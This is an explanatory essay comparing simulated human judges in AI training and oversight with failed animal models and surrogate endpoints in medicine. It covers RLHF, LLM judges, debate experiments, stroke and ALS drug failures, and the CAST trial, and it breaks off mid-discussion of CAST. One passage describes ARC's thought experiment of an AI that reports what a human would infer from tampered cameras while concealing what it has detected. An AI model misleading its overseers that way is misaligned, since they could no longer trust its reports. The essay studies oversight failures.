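# Simulated Humans as Proxies in AI Oversight: Lessons from Failed Animal Models and Surrogate Endpoints

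## What a proxy is, in medicine and in the oversight of AI

A proxy is something that people measure or consult in place of the thing they care about, the target. Proxies are useful when the target is slow, expensive or dangerous to measure. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks and strokes, researchers may have to follow patients for years. High blood pressure is a risk factor for both, and researchers can measure blood pressure in a minute, so many trials use it as a proxy. This example comes from *Surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry by EUPATI, a European organisation that teaches patients about drug development.

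Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar difficulty. They want systems whose answers are helpful, true and safe. The obvious way to check is to ask people, but that takes time and money. Increasingly, developers ask a simulated human instead. This is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, prompted or trained to respond as a person would. Medicine has used substitutes for much longer, and some of them misled doctors badly, so its record can help developers judge when to trust a substitute.

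### Proxies in medicine

An animal model is an animal, often with an induced disease, that researchers use to predict what a treatment will do in people. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* distinguishes using rats this way from studying them to learn about rats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a narrower definition for regulatory work. Its *Overview of the Animal Model Qualification Program* defines a model as a specific combination of a species, a challenge agent (the germ, poison or radiation that makes the animal ill) and a route of exposure. The same species infected by a different route therefore counts as a different model.

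The FDA's programme exists because some targets cannot be measured directly. Researchers may not expose volunteers to smallpox, nerve agents or gamma radiation to see whether a treatment works, and outbreaks or attacks are too rare for field trials. The FDA's *Animal Model Qualification* explains that for such conditions, developers can seek approval under a regulation called the Animal Rule, using animal studies as the evidence that the drug works.

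A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood value, that a trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data. A validated surrogate has strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit, so a company can win approval based on the surrogate alone within a defined context of use. That context is the exact decision, population and conditions for which the proxy has been validated, and using the proxy outside it requires new evidence.

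In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott has already compared large language models (LLMs) with animal models. Trott's example is neuroscientists who record single neurons in rats because the surgery is off limits in people. Rats have a visual system to study but nothing that researchers can recognise as language, so Trott asks whether LLMs could fill the gap. Trott also worries that results from LLMs, like those from mice, may not carry over to people.

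### How human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for turning people's judgments into a training signal. The model first learns from example answers that people wrote. This method is limited because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The rest of the procedure uses such comparisons.

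Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. In an example the survey takes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

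Developers then train a separate model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It assigns every answer a score r, and the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gaps, so the scores have no absolute meaning, and adding ten to all of them would change nothing.

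In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, τ × KL. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets the penalty's weight. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model that drifts too far may produce answers that exploit its weaknesses. Developers usually repeat these steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ongoing process in which they keep renewing the labels and the reward model.

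RLHF relies on a proxy even when people supply every label, because raters judge a limited set of answers and the reward model extends their judgment to all the others. Liu and colleagues call the learned reward a surrogate for the true utility of an answer, which nobody observes directly. Medicine uses "surrogate" for much the same relation.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge in RLHF with a capable language model, which reads the two answers and picks the better one. The reward model and the training can then work as before. In Constitutional AI, an influential early version from 2022, the model judges each pair of answers using a set of principles written by people.

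AI labellers cost less than human raters, but they make a different kind of error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and of AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. Random errors tend to cancel out as more labels are collected. But if an AI labeller slightly favours long answers, more labels won't reduce that preference, and the reward model will learn it as though it were part of the target. Such a labeller can be very reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement, and still be wrong. Human feedback is probably more biased than "low-bias" suggests, though. Trott remarks that psycholinguists already depend on a limited model organism, the English-speaking undergraduate, and paid raters may be no more typical of the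 public that will use the finished system.

### The jobs that simulated humans do

Some tasks need no rater. A program can run code against tests or check a math answer against the known one, and developers use the result directly as the reward. Helpfulness, tone and most safety questions can't be checked this way, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. The judge acts as a simulated human when its output replaces a person's judgment, though simulated humans now have other uses too.

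*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a large-scale use of language models to label preferences in place of people. Human annotators first labelled a "gold" set of comparisons under a strict protocol. A group of language models then labelled further pairs, with similar gold examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on these "silver" labels and checked it against the gold ones. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the next stage, reward models and LLM judges filtered and relabelled a far larger pool of public data without human annotators. The team trained the final models on 26 million pairs.

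*Judging in oversight experiments.* Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as "stand-ins for human judges" and ran roughly 5 million model calls, a scale that no panel of volunteers could match. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by model judges. These experiments closely resemble animal models. Researchers cannot yet test how people would supervise an AI that is better than them at everything, so they induce a similar condition on a smaller scale by pairing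 a weak model with a strong one.

Testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, often requires a customer for it to talk to. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops, a language model plays the customer from a written instruction. In many tests of this type, the simulated user also rates the agent afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people who played the customer across 165 tasks.

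Researchers use language models to forecast what a public would say. They describe a person to the model by age, education and other traits, and ask how that person would answer a survey or behave in an experiment. A more elaborate method builds a "digital twin" from someone's earlier answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one study it covers, Toubia and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,058 people and compared them with their digital twins on a set of social science experiments.

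*Approving an agent's actions.* Some agents now send each proposed action to another model, which allows or blocks it. Without that model, the user would decide.

### Predicting people and being right

Discussions of simulated humans often confuse two aims of these jobs, predicting what people would say and giving the correct verdict. The two coincide whenever people are right, which makes them hard to separate in the data. In the South African example, the rater chose the more accurate answer, but it was also longer and more careful, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

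The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, built a thought experiment around the difference. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* imagines an AI that predicts what a set of cameras will show after a given course of action. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever has really happened. The AI may have detected the tampering, and its developers want to train it to report this. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two possible results of the training. A "human simulator" infers from the footage what a person would infer, while "direct translation" reports what the AI itself has worked out. Both give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so human labels from those cases cannot show which one the training has produced. When a camera is compromised, the answers differ, and even a flawless simulation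 of a human gives the wrong answer.

A milder version of the gap appears in ordinary test scores. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared many reward models on two parts of one benchmark, one built on real human preferences and the other on answers that are unambiguously right or wrong. Their own earlier model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 63.6 on preference and 61.9 on correctness. OffsetBias, a smaller competing model, scored 59.2 and 64.1. On these scores, a developer would choose the Skywork model to predict preferences and OffsetBias to judge correctness. The two scores mostly rise together in the newer Skywork series, but one is still a poor substitute for the other.

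An LLM judge's rate of agreement with raters can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose that raters choose the right one of two answers 80% of the time, and that the judge agrees with them 80% of the time. If its disagreements fall at random, the judge is right in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it disagrees only where the raters were wrong, it is always right. If it disagrees only where they were right, it is right in 60% of cases.

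Forecasting a survey requires only predicting what people will say. If the public is mistaken about what a new tax will cost, a good forecast reproduces the mistake. Simulating users requires predicting how people behave as well as what they think. Real customers leave things out and lose patience, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers who are easier to deal with make an agent look better than it is. τ-bench separately checks the database to determine whether the agent actually changed the booking.

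A model that approves actions must reach the correct verdict. If a tired user would approve a command that deletes the company's records, a model that predicts that approval has failed. But the decision depends partly on the user, since an action that is harmless in general may still be one this user never wanted.

Whether a preference label is a proxy depends on the subject. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a reward model to predict, among other things, the share of annotators who would flag a privacy leak in an AI agent's response. For a social norm, that seems the right thing to predict. For factual claims and code, a rater's preference is only evidence about what is correct, so the Skywork protocol required annotators to look facts up in a search engine and have code executed before they decided. A developer can also set its own standard. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution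 for its Claude models, a long document on the values and behaviour the company wants from them. Claude uses it to rank possible responses, and these rankings can be used to train later versions. A ranking is good if it follows the constitution, even if the average rater would have voted differently.

The judge is the hardest part of an oversight experiment to classify, because whether it is a proxy depends on who will do the judging in practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weak models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems with checkable answers, to test whether debate gives more accurate labels for training. If a model will also supply those labels in practice, only their accuracy matters. An experimenter who wants to know whether debate would help people also needs the model to make mistakes where people do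 and improve where they do. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped their human judges but, in most settings, gave weaker models no comparable benefit.

This problem is smaller in medicine, where the target of a surrogate endpoint is how patients fare. Nobody would accept a blood test merely because it predicts what the doctor will say. In AI, what the rater would say is sometimes the target and sometimes only a proxy for it, so a developer must decide which it is before starting validation.

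Researchers hold three main positions on how to use simulated judgments. Some would let them replace human judgments once the simulation has matched people closely enough on a trial sample, which Hullman and colleagues call validate-then-simulate. Others reply that a match on past cases cannot justify replacement, and would use simulations only for exploratory work, such as deciding which studies are worth running with people. A third group would collect a smaller human sample alongside a large simulated one, and use the differences between the two to correct the simulated results.

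## How animal models are judged, and how they failed

All three positions assume that someone can tell whether a simulation matches people well enough for the job. Psychiatric researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. To test depression drugs on rats and mice, they had to decide whether the state they produced in an animal resembled depression.

### Three kinds of validity

Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, trace the criteria back to 1964, when Janssen listed eight for drug-screening tests, such as speed, simplicity and reproducibility. None of the eight referred to the human illness. In 1969, McKinney and Bunney published the first requirements for animal models, as distinct from screening tests. They required that the animal's symptoms be analogous to the human ones and that treatments that work in people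 also work in the animal. Their other three requirements would suit almost any experiment: observable, measurable changes in behaviour, agreement between observers, and a procedure that others can reproduce. Belzung and Lemoine checked the original paper and found that it differs from the list later papers often credit to McKinney and Bunney, which requires the same cause, symptoms, biochemistry and response to treatment as in people.

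In 1984 Willner proposed the three criteria that most researchers in the field still use. A model has face validity if it looks like the target, which for depression means that the animal's behaviour resembles the symptoms. It has construct validity if it produces its result by the same process as the target. It has predictive validity if results in the model predict results in people. Willner set a high standard for predictive validity. The model should respond to all effective antidepressants, across diverse chemical types, and to no ineffective ones, and drugs that are more potent in patients should also be more potent in the model.

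A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Tadenev and Burgess (2019), in *Model validity for preclinical studies in precision medicine*, give the example of mice with Niemann-Pick disease type C, an inherited disorder in which cholesterol builds up inside cells. Many patients have seizures but the mice don't, so researchers can't use the mice to test a seizure drug. They can still use them to test a therapy that replaces the faulty gene. The original mice also make none of the protein that the gene encodes, whereas most patients make an unstable version of it. A drug that stabilises the protein therefore couldn't work in those mice, even if it worked in patients. Researchers could test such a drug in a strain found later, which has about 15% of the normal amount of the protein, much like the patients.

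Researchers disagree about which criterion matters most. Tadenev and Burgess favour predictive validity for work that leads to clinical trials. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* (van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist, 2009) puts construct validity first, because it gives reasons to expect a result to carry over. The paper gives face validity little weight, since the same behaviour can serve different purposes in different species. It also argues that researchers validate an interpretation of a model's data for a specific use, not the model in general. The FDA's "context of use" applies the same idea to surrogate endpoints.

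Belzung and Lemoine divide the criteria more finely, roughly in the order in which a researcher would build a model. *Homological validity* requires a suitable species and strain. *Pathogenic validity* requires the animal to become ill as patients do, through early adversity such as separation from its mother and then a trigger such as stress in adulthood. *Mechanistic validity* requires the same biological or cognitive mechanism as in patients. They keep face validity, split into behaviour and biological markers, and predictive validity, split into whether the same triggers cause the illness and whether the same treatments relieve it. The finer list makes it easier to say where a model is weak, because "low construct validity" could mean the wrong strain, cause or mechanism, and each has a different remedy.

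### The forced swim test

The forced swim test illustrates all three criteria well because it has been so popular and so disputed. *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States* (Pryce, 2026) describes the original version, which Porsolt and colleagues published in 1977. They placed a rat in a cylinder of water for 15 minutes, and again a day later for five. A rat swims vigorously at first, but after a while it floats, moving only enough to keep its head above water. Porsolt's team gave the rats three doses of a drug between the two sessions, and both types of antidepressant then in use reduced the time spent floating. The team concluded that a floating rat had learned that it could not escape and was in despair.

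The case for face validity rests on that reading, and other researchers challenged it early on. *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* recounts that Hawkins and colleagues accepted the procedure as a way to screen drugs but thought floating simply saved energy. Their rats defecated less in the second session, a sign of less fear, perhaps because someone had rescued them the day before. Porsolt conceded that the procedure was not a model of depression but maintained that it reflected some aspects of depressed mood. *Forced swim stressor* cites a later experiment in which floating rats sank less readily than swimming ones, so floating may be the sensible response. The drugs also act too quickly in the test. Patients usually need one or two weeks of treatment before they improve, but a single dose can change how a mouse swims the same day. Even so, about 70% of researchers who publish results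 from the test accept floating as "depression-like behaviour", according to *Differential expression of Dusp1 and immediate early response genes in the hippocampus*.

The test does worse on construct validity. Prolonged social stress is a major risk factor for depression, whereas the swim test puts a healthy animal in water for a few minutes. Pryce's own alternative starts from the cause by subjecting a mouse to 15 days of social stress. The mouse lives in the cages of aggressive males, which attack it briefly each day, and a perforated divider separates the animals the rest of the time. Pryce then measures whether the mouse has become excessively reactive to threats, one specific feature of depression, and does not claim to have reproduced the whole illness.

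Predictive validity was supposed to be the test's strength, and Belzung and Lemoine score the test highly for predicting the effects of treatment. But the drugs that established this all acted on monoamines, a group of chemical messengers that includes serotonin, so even a perfect record with them is evidence about only one mechanism. If a new drug relieved depression by some other route and had no effect on how long a rat swims, a company that relied on the test would discard it. The company would probably never discover the mistake, because discarded drugs seldom reach patients. Van der Staay and colleagues see this danger in relying too heavily on predictive validity when only a few weak treatments exist to validate a model against.

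The test also produces false positives, since some sedatives reduce floating without treating depression. *Encore*, a review of animal models of mood disorders, reports that large drug companies tested 109 compounds this way. Of the 31 they then tried in people, seven had antidepressant effects, and regulators approved none. That is a low success rate, but it doesn't show how many useful drugs the companies missed, because nobody gave the other 78 to patients.

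### The same criteria for a simulated human

A simulated human has face validity if it passes for a person. Language models meet this criterion easily because they learn from human writing, so meeting it is little evidence that they will predict people well. A simulated customer may complain convincingly and still be much easier to deal with than real customers, a fault Zhou and colleagues found. Once researchers had described floating in the swim test as despair, many went on treating it as despair. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a model that writes "I'm getting frustrated."

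Construct validity means that the simulated human reaches its answer in the same way a person does. A human rater might prefer an answer because she followed the argument, while an LLM judge prefers it because of its confident tone. They will agree as long as the sound arguments are also the confident ones. Asking the judge for its reasons may not expose the difference, because a model can produce a plausible reason regardless of what led to its choice. A better check is to change one feature at a time, such as the tone, the length or a step in the argument, and see whether people's choices and the judge's change in the same way.

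To have predictive validity, a simulated human must predict people's responses to cases it hasn't seen. If the survey or preference labels were in its training data, a good score may reflect memory. Under Willner's stricter version, a simulated rater should also recognise several kinds of improvement, overlook none that people value, report none that people don't care about, and rank large improvements above small ones. LLM judges can share the swim test's weakness. Developers usually validate them on answers from existing models, so a high score is weak evidence that a judge will accurately rate a new model whose answers are good or bad in an unfamiliar way.

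### Stroke drugs that worked only in animals

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain and the tissue beyond it dies. For decades researchers looked for drugs that would protect this tissue. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010) counts about 500 "neuroprotective" treatments that improved outcomes in animals. In patients, only aspirin and very early treatment with alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, had proved effective.

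The failure of NXY-059 was especially discouraging because the evidence for it had looked so good. The drug traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells after a stroke. *Neuroprotection for Stroke* reports that it reduced the volume of dead tissue in animals by as much as 43%, and that it worked in marmosets as well as rodents. It met all the criteria that STAIR, a group of academics and companies, had issued in 1999 to keep weak candidates out of trials. A 2006 review by O'Collins and colleagues, summarised in *Oxidative Stress and the Use of Antioxidants in Stroke*, found that only five of about 550 drugs reported to be effective fully met those criteria. The first large trial, SAINT I, then found that patients given NXY-059 had less disability three months after their strokes. The second, SAINT II, enrolled 3,306 patients within six hours of their strokes and found no benefit.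 *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* cautions that this result counts against one molecule at one dose, given at one time to one group of patients, and that free radicals may still matter in stroke.

Tirilazad, another drug of this type, reduced the damage by 29% on average across 18 studies with 544 animals, but *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research* reports that a review of all six clinical trials found worse outcomes in patients who received it.

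The animal results ranked the drugs in the wrong order. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement of Efficacy* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) pooled the published experiments on 16 treatments. The average effect was 22.5% for tissue plasminogen activator, the drug type that includes alteplase, and 43.8% for NXY-059, so anyone choosing between them on these averages would have picked the drug that failed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the lower figure came from 105 sources and the higher one from only nine, and a drug's average often falls as more laboratories test it under harder conditions. But a developer with a new drug has only a few early studies to go on.

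### The ALS re-tests

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The standard model is a mouse with many copies of a mutated human gene, SOD1, that causes some inherited cases. By 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer, yet only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, and only modestly.

Scott and colleagues (2008), at the ALS Therapy Development Institute, suspected that the published effects were mostly noise. They analysed records from thousands of their own mice to find out what made survival vary without any drug. Survival differed between males and females and was similar among littermates, and some mice had a milder disease because they had lost copies of the mutated gene. A group of ten that happened to include two such mice could appear to benefit from a useless drug. The team then balanced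 its groups for these factors, used larger numbers, and retested eight drugs from major earlier studies at the published doses. None prolonged survival. Over several years the institute tested more than 70 drugs in about 18,000 mice, and none of those worked either.

The eight included riluzole, the one drug known to help patients. The better experiments removed the false positives of the earlier, unreliable studies, but they also failed to detect riluzole's benefit, so the mouse was not a valid model even when the experiments were reliable.

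### TGN1412 and fialuridine

Animal studies also have to show whether a drug is safe enough to try in people. TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to CD28, a protein on their surface. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received about one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction and their organs began to fail, but they survived after intensive care. The developers had chosen that monkey species because the part of CD28 that the antibody binds is the same as in people. Later research traced the difference in response to one group of memory T cells, which carry CD28 in people but not in those monkeys.

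Fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B, had shown no sign of its danger in several animal species when 15 patients began a trial at the US National Institutes of Health in 1993. After some weeks, seven developed liver failure. Five died and two survived with transplants. The drug damages mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and researchers later found that a transporter carries it into human mitochondria but is missing from those of mice. In both cases, the animals matched humans in the respects that people had thought to check, and testing more animals of the same species would not have revealed the problem.

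### Opposite conclusions from the same mice

Severe injuries and infections can set off inflammation throughout the body, and by 2013 nearly 150 trials of drugs to block this response had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) asked whether mice respond as people do. They measured gene activity in the white blood cells of 167 trauma patients, 244 burns patients and four volunteers who had received a small dose of a bacterial toxin. They compared the results with those from mouse models of the same three conditions, each with 16 treated animals and 16 controls.

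The analysis began with 4,918 genes whose activity changed in the human conditions and that had a counterpart in mice. The changes in trauma and burns patients were closely correlated, with an R² of 0.91 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and between 47% and 63% of the genes changed in the same direction, when chance alone would give 50%. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice, but took one to six months or more in patients.

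Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data and concluded the opposite. They kept only the genes that had changed significantly in both species. Among these, 77% to 93% changed in the same direction, and the correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68. Most of the contrast comes from the choice of genes, and part comes from the choice of statistic. Squaring the correlations, which makes them roughly comparable to R², gives 0.18 to 0.46.

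An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose 1,000 genes respond in patients, and 150 of them also respond in mice, 130 in the same direction as in people. The other 850 don't respond in mice, but random variation makes half of them, 425, appear to move in the same direction as in people. Counting all 1,000 genes gives 555 matches, or 56%. Counting only the 150 that respond in both species gives 130 matches, or 87%.

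Seok and colleagues asked the more useful question for predicting patients' responses from mice, because a researcher who has only mice can't select the genes that also change in people. Finding those genes requires the human data that the mouse is supposed to replace. An evaluator can similarly inflate an LLM judge's agreement with people by leaving out the comparisons on which the judge had no clear preference.

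Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment analysis*, used all the measured genes instead of selecting some. They grouped the genes into inflammatory pathways and tested whether the pathways active in one dataset were also active in another. Mice and people overlapped moderately on average, but the mouse models differed widely. Mice injected with *Staphylococcus* matched most of the human studies about as well as those studies matched each other. Mice given a bacterial toxin through a feeding tube showed no correlation with the human studies. The question of whether mice mimic people was therefore too broad. All three analyses concern construct validity; none tested whether a drug that works in the better-matched mouse models also works in patients.

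### How often results carry over

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often animal results mislead. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications that had tried to measure success rates and found values from 0% to 100%. That range partly reflects real differences between diseases and models, and partly different definitions of success.

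*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest recent estimate, combining 122 systematic reviews that covered 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, 50% had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval. Yet the paper also found 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people.

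These figures are compatible because they cover different groups of treatments and measure different outcomes. The 5% approval rate covers all the treatments, half of which nobody had tried in people. The 86% covers only treatments that had human results to compare and at least five published animal studies. For these, the team compared the proportion of animal studies with positive results to the proportion of clinical studies with them. Clinical studies included small pilots and case series, and success on a secondary outcome could count as positive. Approval usually requires acceptable side effects, large trials and a company willing to pay for them. For example, NXY-059's animal studies agreed with its first large trial, but the drug was never approved.

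High concordance is also weaker evidence of predictive validity than it sounds. If 90% of published animal studies and 80% of early clinical studies were positive for every drug, good or bad, the two proportions would be close, but neither would help anyone choose between drugs. To find out whether animal results separate good drugs from bad ones, researchers would have to give patients some drugs that had failed in animals. They rarely do, and Leenaars and colleagues did not expect to find many such trials. In 31% of the cases that Ineichen and colleagues could date, the first animal study appeared after the first clinical trial, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to begin testing in people.

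Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, examined a narrower field, acute injuries in rodents and rabbits, and tracked treatments from studies published between 1990 and 2010. Of 1,257 studies, 251 (20%) led to human trials. From those the team identified 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify. Only three (3.6%) were clear successes, meaning that a regulator had approved a new drug for the injury it was tested on. Fifteen had definitely failed in trials, and 29 had approval for another condition.

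Entwistle and colleagues calculated the 3.6% from drugs that had already reached human trials, a different starting point from the 5% of Ineichen and colleagues. As a share of everything tried in animals, the Entwistle success rate would probably be lower still. With only three successes, the 3.6% has a margin of error from about 1% to 10%. The review also found that the treatments whose animal studies most often led to human trials did badly in those trials. One of these, progesterone for brain injury, failed in two trials with more than 2,000 patients in total.

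### Why the results did not carry over

Poor conduct can make a drug look more effective in animals than it is. If researchers choose which animals get the drug, they may pick the healthier ones without noticing. Random allocation prevents this. If they know which animals had the drug, they may score a doubtful case as an improvement, or find a reason to exclude an animal that died. Blinding prevents that. In the reviews of animal studies that van der Worp and colleagues collected, generally a third or fewer of the studies reported randomisation, and even fewer reported blinded assessment. Of 85 publications on ALS, 21 reported randomisation, 21 reported blinded assessment, and one included a calculation, made in advance, of how many animals were needed. Small samples do particular harm when journals prefer significant results, because a small experiment reaches significance only when the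 measured effect is unusually large, which is often due to chance.

*Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes an analysis by Bebarta and colleagues of 290 emergency-medicine studies in animals or cells. The odds of a significant finding were 3.4 times as high without randomisation and 3.2 times as high without blinding. But a larger analysis of stroke experiments, which van der Worp and colleagues also discuss, found that neither practice significantly affected the size of the reported benefit.

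*Mismatch with patients.* Even a well-run experiment can mislead if the animals differ from the patients in ways that matter. Researchers typically tested stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, while most patients are old and have several illnesses. *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* notes that some researchers gave the drug before they blocked the artery, but doctors can only treat a stroke after it starts. In cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes on average and people after about 19.4, according to Ineichen and colleagues. Some mismatches are harder to foresee. Natalizumab worked against multiple sclerosis in both animals and patients, but it had a severe side effect that depended on a virus rodents don't carry.

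*Selective publication.* Only about 2% of the publications on stroke treatments that Sena and colleagues examined reported no significant effect on the amount of dead tissue. Results from imprecise experiments should scatter evenly above and below the true effect, but low results were scarce. The researchers used a method called trim-and-fill, which adds estimates of the missing results and recalculates the average. It added 214 experiments to the 1,359 on record, and the average benefit fell from 31.3% to 23.8%. The method detected no missing experiments for NXY-059, probably because there were too few studies, but a separate review had found four unpublished experiments on that drug, two of which showed no effect.

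The average benefit is still substantial after correction, so selective publication alone can't explain why most of these drugs did nothing for patients. The causes also need different remedies. Medicine's reforms, such as reporting guidelines, deal mainly with conduct and publication, and they can't fix the mismatch between young rats and old patients. Such mismatches make animal results less predictive, and in Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, a small loss of predictive validity can cancel the gain from testing many times more compounds.

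### What defenders of animal models reply

Leenaars and colleagues describe two camps. One believes that species differ too much for animals to predict human responses at all. The other believes that animals generally do predict them and blames poor experiments for the recent failures. Defenders of animal models can also put some of the blame on the clinical trials. Several stroke trials allowed treatment hours past the point when it had stopped working in animals. Mark Tricklebank of the drug company Eli Lilly, speaking at a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Current Animal Models* (2013), cited an analysis suggesting that many drugs abandoned as ineffective had never been adequately tested in people.

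Approval rates are also a crude measure of a model's quality. In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026), who wants to replace animal testing, accepts that drugs also fail because of a lack of money, manufacturing problems or a small market. Sueur classified 86 works that cite the 5% figure and found ten that defend animal models, all with conditions. Sueur also argues that badly conducted studies can't be the main problem, because more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects. That doesn't follow, because removing bias should shrink inflated effects, and the smaller estimates may well be better at separating drugs that work from drugs that don't. The ALS re-tests are stronger evidence for Sueur's position, since the improved experiments still missed riluzole's benefit.

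Animal models have also had successes. Tadenev and Burgess describe one in spinal muscular atrophy, once the leading genetic cause of death in infants. Patients lack a working copy of the gene SMN1, but they survive for a time because a similar human gene, SMN2, produces a little of the same protein. It produces only a little because cells usually leave out one segment when they copy the gene's instructions. Mice have no SMN2, and without their own version of SMN1 they die as embryos, so researchers removed the mouse gene and inserted human SMN2. They could then use these mice to test drugs that make cells keep the segment. One such drug, nusinersen, became the first approved treatment for the disease.

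That success depended on knowing exactly which part of the human mechanism the mouse lacked. Nobody understands depression, or how a rater comes to prefer one answer to another, that well.

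## Surrogate endpoints that misled, and the statistics that explain why

A trial in patients removes the gap between species, but it may still measure a proxy, called a surrogate endpoint. Surrogate endpoints seem much safer to rely on than results in mice because they are measured in people who have the disease and take the actual drug. In the most famous failure, doctors also had a convincing explanation for why the surrogate should work.

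### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors then have extra beats, which come before the heart has filled with blood. Most of these beats are harmless in themselves, but survivors who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly, even after researchers allowed for how badly the heart was damaged. Recordings from patients who happened to be wearing a portable monitor when they died suggested that about 80% of these sudden deaths began with a rapid, abnormal rhythm, which an extra beat could set off. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths and prescribed them widely.

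The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test that expectation. Patients first tried the study drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to see whether one of them suppressed the extra beats. The investigators randomised only the patients for whom a drug worked, giving them either that drug or a placebo, so every randomised patient had already done well on the surrogate. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727.

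In April the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths and was surprised by them, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the rise in total mortality at 2.5-fold, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. The final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), found 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, a 2.4-fold rise.

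Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent (43 deaths with the drugs, 16 without). The drugs also raised deaths from other heart problems from 5 to 17. Most of these were due to shock after a new heart attack, and counting extra beats could not have revealed the increase.

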